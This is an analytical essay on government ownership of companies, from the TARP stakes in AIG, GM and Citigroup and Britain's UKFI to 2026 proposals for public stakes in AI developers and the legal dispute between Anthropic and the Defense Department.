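Officials had no deadline for selling. They had to balance financial stability against the taxpayers' return, which gave them more room for judgment than the single goal in the Corker-Warner bill.

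Allison (2009), in *Written Testimony of Herbert M. Allison, Jr., Assistant Secretary for Financial Stability*, described the voting rule to Congress. The Treasury had acquired almost 34 percent of Citigroup's common stock. It could vote freely on directors, mergers, new shares and changes to the charter, but on everything else it had to divide its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If they split 70 to 30 on a minor proposal, the Treasury would split its votes 70 to 30, and the result would not change.

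At GM, the agreement restricted the Treasury's votes only after the company sold shares to the public. Until then, the Treasury could vote its 60.8 percent as it chose, except that it had to support the directors nominated by two other shareholders, the Canadian government and a health care trust for GM's retirees. The Treasury had designated ten of the thirteen directors.

These rules limited the Treasury less than they might seem to, because it kept the power to choose directors, which is the main power an owner needs to control a company. The AIG trustees had used the same power to replace most of AIG's board. The Treasury's restraint therefore depended mainly on which directors it chose and whether officials left them alone.

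Direct ownership still had serious arguments in its favor. Brown and Clowers explained that it gave the government the most control and let it manage its stakes as one portfolio, while a trust would largely remove the government's accountability for the investment. Voters can blame an administration for what the Treasury does with its shares, but the AIG trustees were harder to hold to account, as Towns found when he asked for their minutes. Trustees would also need their own experts, and the AIG trustees had relied heavily on the New York Fed for information. Allison added that meddling could lower a company's value and delay its return to private owners. A government that wants to sell soon therefore has a good financial reason to leave managers alone.

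Allison's argument is weak because the officials do not receive the money from a sale. A politician may gain more from saving a factory than from a slightly better share price that few voters will notice. Verret's *Treasury Inc* models the incentives of politicians who control shares. He thought corporate theory was poorly suited to this kind of controlling shareholder.

### Whether the Treasury kept its promise

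The promise took effect only after officials had set their conditions, which left room for policy goals. Chrysler had to either make enough cars in the United States to equal 40 percent of its US sales or keep its US production at no less than 90 percent of the 2008 level. GM agreed to build a small car in an idle unionized factory. The Italian carmaker Fiat could increase its stake in Chrysler by meeting goals such as producing a car that got 40 miles per gallon.

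Treasury officials told GAO that they did not plan to use their shares to pursue social policy, but conceded that some requirements reflected the administration's views on the responsible use of public money. An ordinary investor might have demanded a viable business plan, but would hardly have cared where the cars were made. By writing these goals into contracts, officials could influence the companies for years without breaking their promise to be hands-off.

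After that, the officials seem to have mostly kept their word. Brown and Clowers reported that the Treasury's ownership had not involved it in the companies' daily operations. Their finding was preliminary, and auditors are more likely to learn about a formal instruction than a telephone call. But no comparable evidence shows that Treasury officials routinely managed the companies.

Members of Congress had made no such promise. *Government Ownership of GM* (2009), a post on the blog Truth on the Market, pointed out within days that the president's assurances could not bind everyone in government. When GM and Chrysler planned to close hundreds of dealerships, members of Congress complained to Treasury officials. Barney Frank persuaded GM to delay closing a parts warehouse in his district. In December 2009 Congress passed a law that gave the rejected dealers a right to arbitration.

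A trust might have helped with the complaints, since Treasury officials could have replied truthfully that the shares were not theirs to vote. It would not have shielded the companies from the new law, which applied no matter who owned them. Frank did not need a shareholder's help because he could speak to GM's chief executive himself.

In *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (2010), the corporate law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argued that such calls matter because government ownership makes interference easier and less visible. A chief executive may ignore a suggestion a legislator makes at a party, but the same suggestion carries "an entirely different weight" when the government owns between 30 and 80 percent of the company. Kahan and Rock thought the known cases, including pressure on Citigroup to lend more to small businesses, were "only the tip of the iceberg."

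That prediction is hard to test, because informal pressure leaves few records. Politicians also pressure companies that the government does not own, particularly banks that need government approval for other things. Kahan and Rock are probably right that ownership adds to the pressure, but their examples do not show by how much.

### UK Financial Investments and Stephen Hester

Britain used an arrangement partway between a trust and direct ownership. In November 2008, after agreeing to buy large stakes in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds, the government created UK Financial Investments (UKFI) to manage them. UKFI was an ordinary company wholly owned by the Treasury. Its board combined people from business with senior civil servants. The chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appointed the chairman, and the Treasury, as owner, could replace the board members.

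UKFI's main goal was to protect and create value for taxpayers, with due regard for financial stability and competition between banks. It had no deadline for selling the shares. Unlike the AIG trustees, it had a small professional staff to study the banks and talk to their managers. But the AIG trustees had some legal protection against dismissal, while UKFI's directors worked for a company owned by the department they were supposed to keep at a distance.

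The arrangement was tested twice under Stephen Hester, who became chief executive of RBS in late 2008. The government came to own more than 80 percent of the bank. In January 2012 the RBS board awarded Hester a bonus of 3.6 million shares, worth about £963,000, on top of his £1.2 million salary. The prime minister, David Cameron, did not block the bonus and pointed out that it was less than half the previous year's.

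The opposition Labour Party then said it would force a House of Commons vote on the bonus. On 29 January, three days after the award became public, Hester gave it up. Neither UKFI nor the government had used its shareholder votes, and the board had not withdrawn the award.

UKFI gave ministers a reason to leave the decision to the bank, as an arm's-length body should. It could not protect Hester from public anger or a parliamentary debate, and he ended up without the money, as he would have if a minister had canceled it. Similarly, in 2009 many AIG employees promised to return bonuses that the company's lawyers said they were owed. In both cases the public knew it owned most of the company, and who legally held the shares made little difference to its view of the pay.

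Hester's departure is a harder case. On 12 June 2013 RBS announced that he would leave later that year, although he had been willing to stay longer. The chairman, Philip Hampton, presented this as the board's decision and said the bank needed someone to lead it through its return to private ownership and beyond. Newspapers reported that the Treasury had wanted a change. The chancellor, George Osborne, was then considering splitting off the bank's bad loans, a plan Hester had resisted.

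The two accounts are compatible, because the board could sincerely have wanted a new chief executive for the sale and also known that its main owner agreed. Majority shareholders often discuss such changes with a chairman, so the Treasury's interest was not improper in itself. But UKFI existed so that the board would hear from a commercial investor rather than a politician with views on British lending. If Osborne's wishes influenced the decision, UKFI failed at its main task, even though RBS followed the usual corporate procedure.

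That same month, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that ministers had interfered in the banks despite UKFI and recommended winding the company up. The government kept UKFI for the time being. It later became part of a larger body that also belongs to the Treasury and has a board accountable to Treasury ministers, according to the encyclopedia entry *UK Government Investments*.

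The British government had no deadline, so it could wait for better prices, but it still lost about £10 billion on RBS. It sold its last shares in the bank, by then called NatWest, in May 2025, after more than sixteen years. The US Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013 and received $10.4 billion less than the aid it had given, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014). Neither loss is strong evidence of how well officials managed the shares, because the governments had paid high prices to prevent a collapse, whereas the AIG trust had paid almost nothing for its stake.

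### Whether shareholders can hold a government to account

In private companies, the other shareholders can also protect themselves from a domineering owner by suing. Kahan and Rock illustrated this with an imaginary investor who owns 60 percent of one company and 80 percent of another. If he makes the first company give the second $100 for nothing, he loses $60 on one stake and gains $80 on the other, for a net gain of $20. The first company's other shareholders lose $40. Under Delaware law they can sue him, and the transaction must meet a strict standard of "entire fairness." A judge can stop it or award damages.

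They then replaced the investor with the Treasury, which might press a car lender it controls to give cheap loans to the customers of a carmaker it controls. The lender's shareholders would lose in the same way, but they would be much less likely to win a lawsuit. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, so the shareholders would have to sue in federal court under one of the few laws in which Congress has given that consent.

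The shareholders could still sue the lender's directors in Delaware. Kahan and Rock advised Delaware's judges to avoid such cases, because a state that depends on income from corporate law should not provoke a conflict with the federal government. They suggested using a rule that lets a judge dismiss a case when an essential party, here the government, cannot be brought into it.

Starr's two lawsuits over the AIG rescue later showed how hard such cases are to win, since neither brought the shareholders any money.

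In a longer article with the same title, Kahan and Rock (2011) reviewed the structures that governments had used to limit political interference, including nonvoting stock, independent directors, trusts and separate management companies. They concluded that none gave other shareholders robust protection. That left a choice between inventing new forms of accountability and ending government ownership quickly.

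Their conclusion is persuasive about minority shareholders, and the AIG trust is a good example, since its trustees believed they owed their duties to the Treasury. It is less decisive about political control, because trustees can ignore the other shareholders' interests and still make it harder for a president to choose a company's directors. "Robust" is also a demanding standard. A structure that slows officials down, or forces them to interfere in public, may be worth having even if a determined government could get around it.

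Verret was more hopeful about trusts, and he also proposed that the Treasury avoid the problem by taking a special kind of option instead of shares. Like the warrants that officials dropped at AIG, such options would carry no votes at first. But Verret (2010) recognized that the government could also control the companies it had rescued by regulating their pay. Neither nonvoting securities nor the Corker-Warner trust would have stopped Feinberg from setting salaries.

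Older evidence suggests that temporary government ownership need not ruin a company. In *The Government as a Shareholder*, Kole and Mulherin (1997) studied companies that the US government took over as enemy property around the time of the Second World War and later sold. While the government owned them, these companies performed about as well as private companies in the same industries. This is evidence that officials don't always run businesses badly. It is weaker evidence that they don't interfere, because a company can earn normal profits while doing favors for politicians, and few voters followed these companies as closely as voters later followed AIG or RBS.

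## Proposals for government shares in AI developers

The government became AIG's owner because the company was about to fail. In 2026, American politicians and executives began discussing public stakes in AI developers that had not asked for a rescue. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a federal commission that would vote half the shares in every large AI company. OpenAI suggested a much smaller gift of stock, and President Trump talked about making the public a partner in the industry. Only Sanders has set out in detail who would vote the shares.

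### How the Sanders bill would take half of each company

Senator Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, on any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics. The shares would go into a fund at the Treasury. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

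The tax would dilute existing owners. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury and leave its old owners with half the company. The Treasury would get half of every class of stock, and therefore half the votes, even at companies where founders now have control through special shares. Whenever the company issued more stock, it would owe the fund a matching amount. The bill would also override company charter limits and shareholder approval requirements, the kinds of rules that had complicated the government's plans for its AIG stake.

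Half the votes is just short of a majority, but it would usually be enough, because the other shareholders could only tie with the commission, and only if every one of them voted against it. A company that resisted might do worse, because the bill calculates the penalty for underpayment as if the tax were 60 percent.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That is about $350 billion a year, and it is unclear where the cash would come from. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, pointed out that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were losing billions of dollars a year, and companies in that position rarely pay dividends. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares.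 If dividends fell short, Congress would have to find the money elsewhere, or the commission would have to choose to sell shares and give up the votes that come with them.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee, where it remained in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

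### Who would sit on the commission

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. It would be part of the Treasury Department, with seven members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The president would have to pick each of them from a list supplied by a congressional leader:

- The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair, a representative of labor, an expert on AI, and a representative of public safety or national security.
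- The Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the vice-chair, an expert on managing public funds, and an expert on privacy.

The leaders of each chamber's majority would write every list of names, so Sanders's office overstates the minority's role when it describes the names as bipartisan. The leaders would have to consult a senior committee member from the other party on five of the seats, but nobody on the chair and vice-chair. The bill's main protection for the minority is that no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could try to send the president a single name.

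Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." On paper, this is much stronger protection than in the Corker-Warner bill, whose trustees the president could have removed at will. But the terms are not staggered. If all seven commissioners took office at about the same time, their terms would also end at about the same time, and a later president and Congress could replace them all.

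The bill is stricter about conflicts of interest than the AIG trust agreement was. Commissioners could not own any part of an AI company covered by the tax, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving office. They would have to publish their votes at least every three months. Unlike the AIG trustees, they would have their own staff, but salaries would be capped at the level of a senior official, which would make it hard for them to compete with AI developers for technical experts.

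### What the commissioners would pursue

The AIG trustees were supposed to think mainly about the value of the shares they held in trust. The commissioners would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would manage the fund in consultation with the Secretary of Labor, a member of the president's cabinet. The bill does not rank the goals, so the commissioners could claim to be following the law whether they held back a model for safety testing or rushed it out to keep the developer solvent.

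The commission would also have to put as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors would have to advance the five goals, and the bill would protect them from liability even when doing so hurt the company's finances. The protection would also cover decisions by the whole board that advanced the goals. Kahan and Rock had pointed out that the other shareholders of a government-controlled company could at least sue its directors in Delaware. Under the Sanders bill, those shareholders would probably lose most of these cases.

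The bill would bar the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies, which may conflict with the bill's purpose. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when the same owner would send directors with the same goals to every large developer. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Asking all developers to slow down would be more effective, but it looks a lot like the coordination that the bill forbids.

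The drafting is also inconsistent about whether commissioners could sit on company boards. One provision disqualifies anyone who serves on an AI company's board, while another requires reports on what "each commissioner serving on the board" has done there.

### OpenAI's offer, Trump's remarks and Anthropic's taxes

OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The paper left the fund's size and funding for policymakers and companies to work out.

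A more specific proposal emerged on 2 July, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* reports that other leading American developers would also contribute 5 percent each under the plan. OpenAI would donate its shares rather than sell them (The Next Web, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted that no other developer had said it would take part. The conversations were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

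The reported plan covers who would get the money but not who would vote the shares. It is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned corporation that invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Alaska fund is a good precedent for the payments but not for voting the shares, because a fund that spreads its money across many investments seldom has to decide how any one company should be run. A fund holding 5 percent of each of a few AI developers, by contrast, would be a prominent shareholder in all of them.

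Trump's remarks were also about money. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public," which would become the companies' partner. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that officials had discussed voluntary transfers of shares, with the returns funding public purposes such as payments to households. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still presenting the idea later that month as a way to make Americans rich. He had ordered work on a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but according to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objected that an executive order cannot create one.

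Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has floated a "digital dividend" that would tax the AI sector to fund payments to Americans. The government would hold no shares under this plan, so officials would have no vote in electing directors. It would still benefit from the industry's profits, because it would collect more tax when AI companies did well. Leddy notes that Anthropic has also called for national sovereign wealth funds, so it has not ruled out public ownership.

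### Intel and the promise to vote with the board

A government can also own shares and agree to limit how it uses them. In August 2025 the U.S. government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel using the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes domestic chip factories. Intel announced that the government would be a passive owner with no board seat and no special right to information. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters requiring shareholder approval, with limited exceptions.

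On minor matters at Citigroup, the Treasury voted its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders, which left the results unchanged. At Intel, the government normally votes with the board. This keeps officials from using the government's votes against managers, but it also makes it harder for other shareholders to remove a bad board.

The agreement restricts little besides how the government votes. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan kept his job, but Trump did not need shares to make the demand, and a promise about voting would not stop him from making another. The government also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel if the company gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business, so the government kept some influence over Intel's strategy by contract.

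Axios reported in July 2026 that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent since the deal, during a broad rally in chip stocks. The gain is a good argument for the investment but little evidence of whether the voting terms were wise.

### The case for votes and the case for going without them

Sanders favors voting shares because, he argues, money alone would come too late. A dividend might compensate someone who had lost a job to AI, but a director could object before the company made the decision. His office said the commission would "block decisions that hurt the American people" and push for policies that help them. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, similarly argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits.

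A passive stake could even discourage caution, because voters who receive a check that grows with AI profits have a reason to oppose rules that would reduce it. Trump seems to see this as an advantage, since he said that people who benefited from AI's success were "going to like it better."

The case for passive shares is that voters can already control companies by electing people who pass laws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules." A law applies to every developer, including those the government does not own, and legislators have to vote for it in public. A director can influence a company in a private meeting, and the public may never learn what happened.

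Officials also have other ways to act quickly. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, and Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals. The government owned no shares in either company. Sanders's best reply is that an administration can drop such restrictions as quickly as it imposes them, and this one lifted Anthropic's within weeks. Directors would remain after the restrictions ended, and they would see plans that a regulator might not hear about until a model was finished.

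### Objections to public ownership

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the most alarmed objection, writing that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion." He predicted that officials would use AI to rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and spy on Americans. He joked that he could almost support the Sanders proposal "as a stupidity tax," and blamed AI executives for frightening the public with talk of mass job losses.

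Sacks's fear is reasonable where officials could choose a developer's directors, because directors can replace the people who decide how a model behaves. It applies to the Sanders commission, particularly if one party controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. It is much less reasonable for a 5 percent stake without voting rights. Sacks also treats ownership as the main danger, although a government could use contracts and regulation to pressure a private developer into surveillance.

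Conflicts of interest are harder to prevent, because they arise even if the government never votes its shares. DeHaven pointed out that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, and he doubted it could stay neutral while owning part of them. Senator Angus King of Maine made the same point in Chalfant (2026), *Debatable*, asking whether officials would pass a regulation that hurt the profits of a company the government partly owned. An independent commission would help only a little, since the regulators and the Treasury would still know who received the money.

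Other senators worried about favoritism. Tim Kaine of Virginia said the Defense Department's existing stakes made rival bidders think they could not win contracts. Mike Rounds of South Dakota feared the government would tie itself to one company and then find that another had a better product. Taking the same share of every large developer, as both Sanders and OpenAI propose, would address much of this concern, but it would not reassure a start-up too small to be included or a foreign company competing for the same contract.

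Sanders and the Cato Institute also disagree about whether the public has a claim to the shares. Cato's analysts argue that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned, not from stock they made private companies hand over. Sanders replies that developers trained their models on humanity's books, songs and code, mostly without permission or payment. That is a good argument that developers owe somebody money, but it is less clear that they owe it to the federal government rather than to the writers and musicians whose work they used.

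The developers' motives have also drawn suspicion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests they may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. The Sanders bill would bar the fund from bailing out AI companies, but a later Congress could pay for a rescue with other money, and might be more willing to if every household owned part of the industry.

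### How these stakes differ from a seizure

A company that donates 5 percent of its stock does not give up control. The Sanders bill is much closer to a seizure, because it would take half of each company whether or not the owners agreed. But the existing managers would stay, and the commission would have to act through shareholder votes and the companies' boards.

The courts might have to decide whether such a tax was really a taking that required compensation. Congress would have approved it, so the owners could not simply repeat Starr's complaint that officials had acted without authority. They could prove a loss more easily than Starr could, but the appeals court in Starr's case ruled in 2017 that a claim over newly issued shares belonged to the company. If courts applied that ruling here, each company's board would decide whether to sue, and the commission would soon have elected many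 of the board's members.

In an outright seizure, the government runs the business. President Wilson put the country's telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office in 1918 and returned them to private hands the next year (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, warned fellow executives in June 2026 that people who wanted to nationalize the leading AI developers had momentum.

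Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for government control in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become as important to military power as nuclear weapons, and argued that no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies and that no private chief executive should command it. He wanted a government-led project with a proper chain of command and military-grade security. He thought developers might join it through something like defense contracts, in which case the government could direct their work without owning shares.

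## Would an AIG-style trust protect a seized AI developer?

A trust like AIG's would fall between the commission Sanders proposed and the government-led project Aschenbrenner wanted. The government would own most of a developer, but people outside the government would choose its directors. A hypothetical case can show how much protection this would give.

### A hypothetical seizure

Suppose Congress passes a law taking control of a leading AI developer. The company issues new shares carrying 79.9 percent of its votes, and three trustees hold them under an agreement copied from AIG's. The Treasury Department takes the New York Fed's place in the agreement, so it appoints the trustees, reads their minutes and can dismiss any it reasonably finds untrustworthy or derelict. The developer keeps its managers and directors, sells AI models to the public, and has large defense contracts. The law does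 not limit officials' existing powers over companies.

The trust would be weaker with the Treasury in the New York Fed's place. The New York Fed had its own interests as a lender, but its president was not a cabinet member. The Treasury secretary, who is one, would be judging trustees whose job was to resist the secretary's colleagues.

Three provisions of the New York Fed's agreement that hardly mattered at AIG could matter a great deal here:

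- Under Section 3.05(h), trustees who face conflicting demands over the trust may refuse all of them until a court gives a final ruling or somebody agrees to cover their losses. Appeals could make that a long wait.
- Under Section 3.05(c), a trustee who receives a court order or an administrative order may comply with it, and is not liable even if the order later turns out to have had no legal force. A trustee who gives in to an unlawful order is therefore about as safe as one who resists.
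- Under Section 2.03(b), a single available trustee can cast the trust's votes if waiting could do serious harm. If the Treasury dismissed two trustees, the third could replace the whole board alone.

Officials now want the developer to dismiss its chief executive, release a powerful new model before its safety tests are finished, and drop a contractual limit on how the military uses its models.

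### Dismissing the chief executive

The trust would be most useful against an order to dismiss the chief executive. If the board refused the order, officials would need shareholder votes to replace the directors. In Delaware, a majority shareholder can often do this in writing without waiting for an annual meeting. If the Treasury held the shares, the secretary might be able to change the board over a weekend. With a trust, at least two trustees would normally have to agree, and they could refuse if they thought the chief executive was doing a good job.

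Officials could still bypass the trustees. At AIG, they removed Willumstad through the terms of a loan, before the government had any shares. A developer that relied on federal money or computing power could face the same condition.

The government could also use security rules to influence who runs the company. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and its senior manager normally needs a personal clearance too. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If officials withdrew the chief executive's clearance, the board might have to choose between keeping that person and keeping the company's classified work. Judges are reluctant to review clearance decisions, so a lawsuit would probably not help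 much.

### Releasing a model early

Shareholders do not normally vote on product releases. Officials would take an order to release a model straight to the chief executive, and if the chief executive agreed, the trustees might learn about it from the news. The trustees could not run the company, just as AIG's trustees could not stop the bonuses of March 2009. They could replace the directors afterward, but by then the model might have done harm, or someone might have copied it.

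If the chief executive refused, officials would have limited power to force a release. Most of their tools are better suited to stopping one, as officials did with OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026.

Officials could try to speed up a release by offering money or writing early delivery dates into contracts. They could also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents have used to make companies put defense orders ahead of other work. The act might get an unfinished model to the Pentagon, but it is much less clear that it could force a company to release the model to the public, since that is not a defense order.

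Officials who wanted a public release would therefore probably need the board to appoint a more willing chief executive. The trust would make replacing a cautious chief executive harder, but it would not restrain one who was reckless.

### Dropping a limit on military use

The order to drop a military limit has a close precedent. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two such limits, although the government owned no shares in the company.

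The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill without human control. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

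On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a vendor because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to justify together, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

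Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of one of the resulting lawsuits, reports that the department canceled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems. The department also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

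Officials did all this without a shareholder vote, and they could do the same to a company whose shares were in a trust. But the trust would take away the easier option of electing new directors. If officials had controlled 79.9 percent of Anthropic's votes, they could have elected directors who would dismiss Amodei and sign the contract, perhaps without a public dispute. If trustees held those votes and refused to elect such directors, officials would be left with the methods they used against Anthropic, which attracted publicity and lawsuits.

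However, trustees with AIG's instructions might not refuse. They would mainly aim to maximize the value of the shares, and a developer that could lose billions of dollars in contracts because of the limit would be worth more without it.

### How the courts have ruled on the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon relied on two different supply chain laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. The courts have so far disagreed.

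In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models the military was using, although the memorandum relied on the idea that it did. The department had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, telling the company "we are very close here."

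Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer argued that the military faces too much uncertainty when a vendor it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." This is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it does not explain why a defense contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work.

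In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that a refusal by Anthropic was the "impetus" for the designation. But the judges gave more weight to the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during an armed conflict than to one company's financial losses.

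At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed to think AI's unpredictability was reason enough for the Pentagon to worry. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin later pointed out that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model.

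On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology and had not exceeded his powers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic has a judgment against the wider ban, but the designation that the appeals court upheld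 remains in force.

### Whether the developer would still have a private company's rights

Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because the company has constitutional rights against the government, which a seized developer might not have. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the artist Michael Lebron sued Amtrak for rejecting his political billboard. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that it was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress had created it by special law to pursue public goals and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

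The same rule could help the developer's users. If the developer were part of the government, users could challenge it for suppressing their political views, which might ease David Sacks's fear that officials would use AI to enforce conformity. But the developer probably could not claim free speech rights against officials who punished it for criticizing them.

Whether *Lebron* would apply depends largely on how long the government intends to keep control. The Court distinguished Amtrak from a private company whose shares the government holds temporarily. In 2017 the appeals court in Washington relied on that distinction when it held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not part of the government, even though a federal agency had taken control of it. AIG's trustees were supposed to sell their shares eventually, and a similar duty would help a developer keep its private status. If Congress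 wanted the trustees to keep control for as long as AI was dangerous, the company would look more like Amtrak, although Congress would have seized it rather than founded it.

### Whether the trustees would be federal officers

The Constitution's Appointments Clause limits who can appoint "Officers of the United States." Courts treat people as officers if they hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority under federal law. The president must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who generally work under the supervision of other officers.

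AIG's trustees had a fair argument that they were not officers. They voted shares, as private investors do, and could not make regulations or prosecute anyone. The trustees of a seized AI developer would have a weaker argument, because they would get their power from an act of Congress and use it to protect public safety and national security.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a ruling on the president's power to dismiss officials, supports arguments on both sides. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. He also noted that Congress has chartered bodies with no such power, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. Trustees who only elected directors might persuade a court that they too had no executive power. That would be much harder if they could also decide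 when an AI model was safe to release.

If the trustees were officers, the Treasury secretary could probably not appoint them. A department head can appoint only inferior officers, who generally have a supervisor, and three people with "absolute discretion" over a company's shares have no obvious one. The president would have to nominate them and the Senate would have to confirm them. Letting the New York Fed choose the trustees, as it did at AIG, would be even riskier, because a regional reserve bank is not a department.

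### Whether the president could dismiss the trustees

Before 2026, Congress might have protected the trustees from dismissal by organizing them as an independent commission. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the president from dismissing the bureau's single director without a good reason. But it still allowed such protection for expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power, and for inferior officers with limited duties.

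*Slaughter* largely ruled out a protected commission. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He did not accuse her of misconduct, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners.

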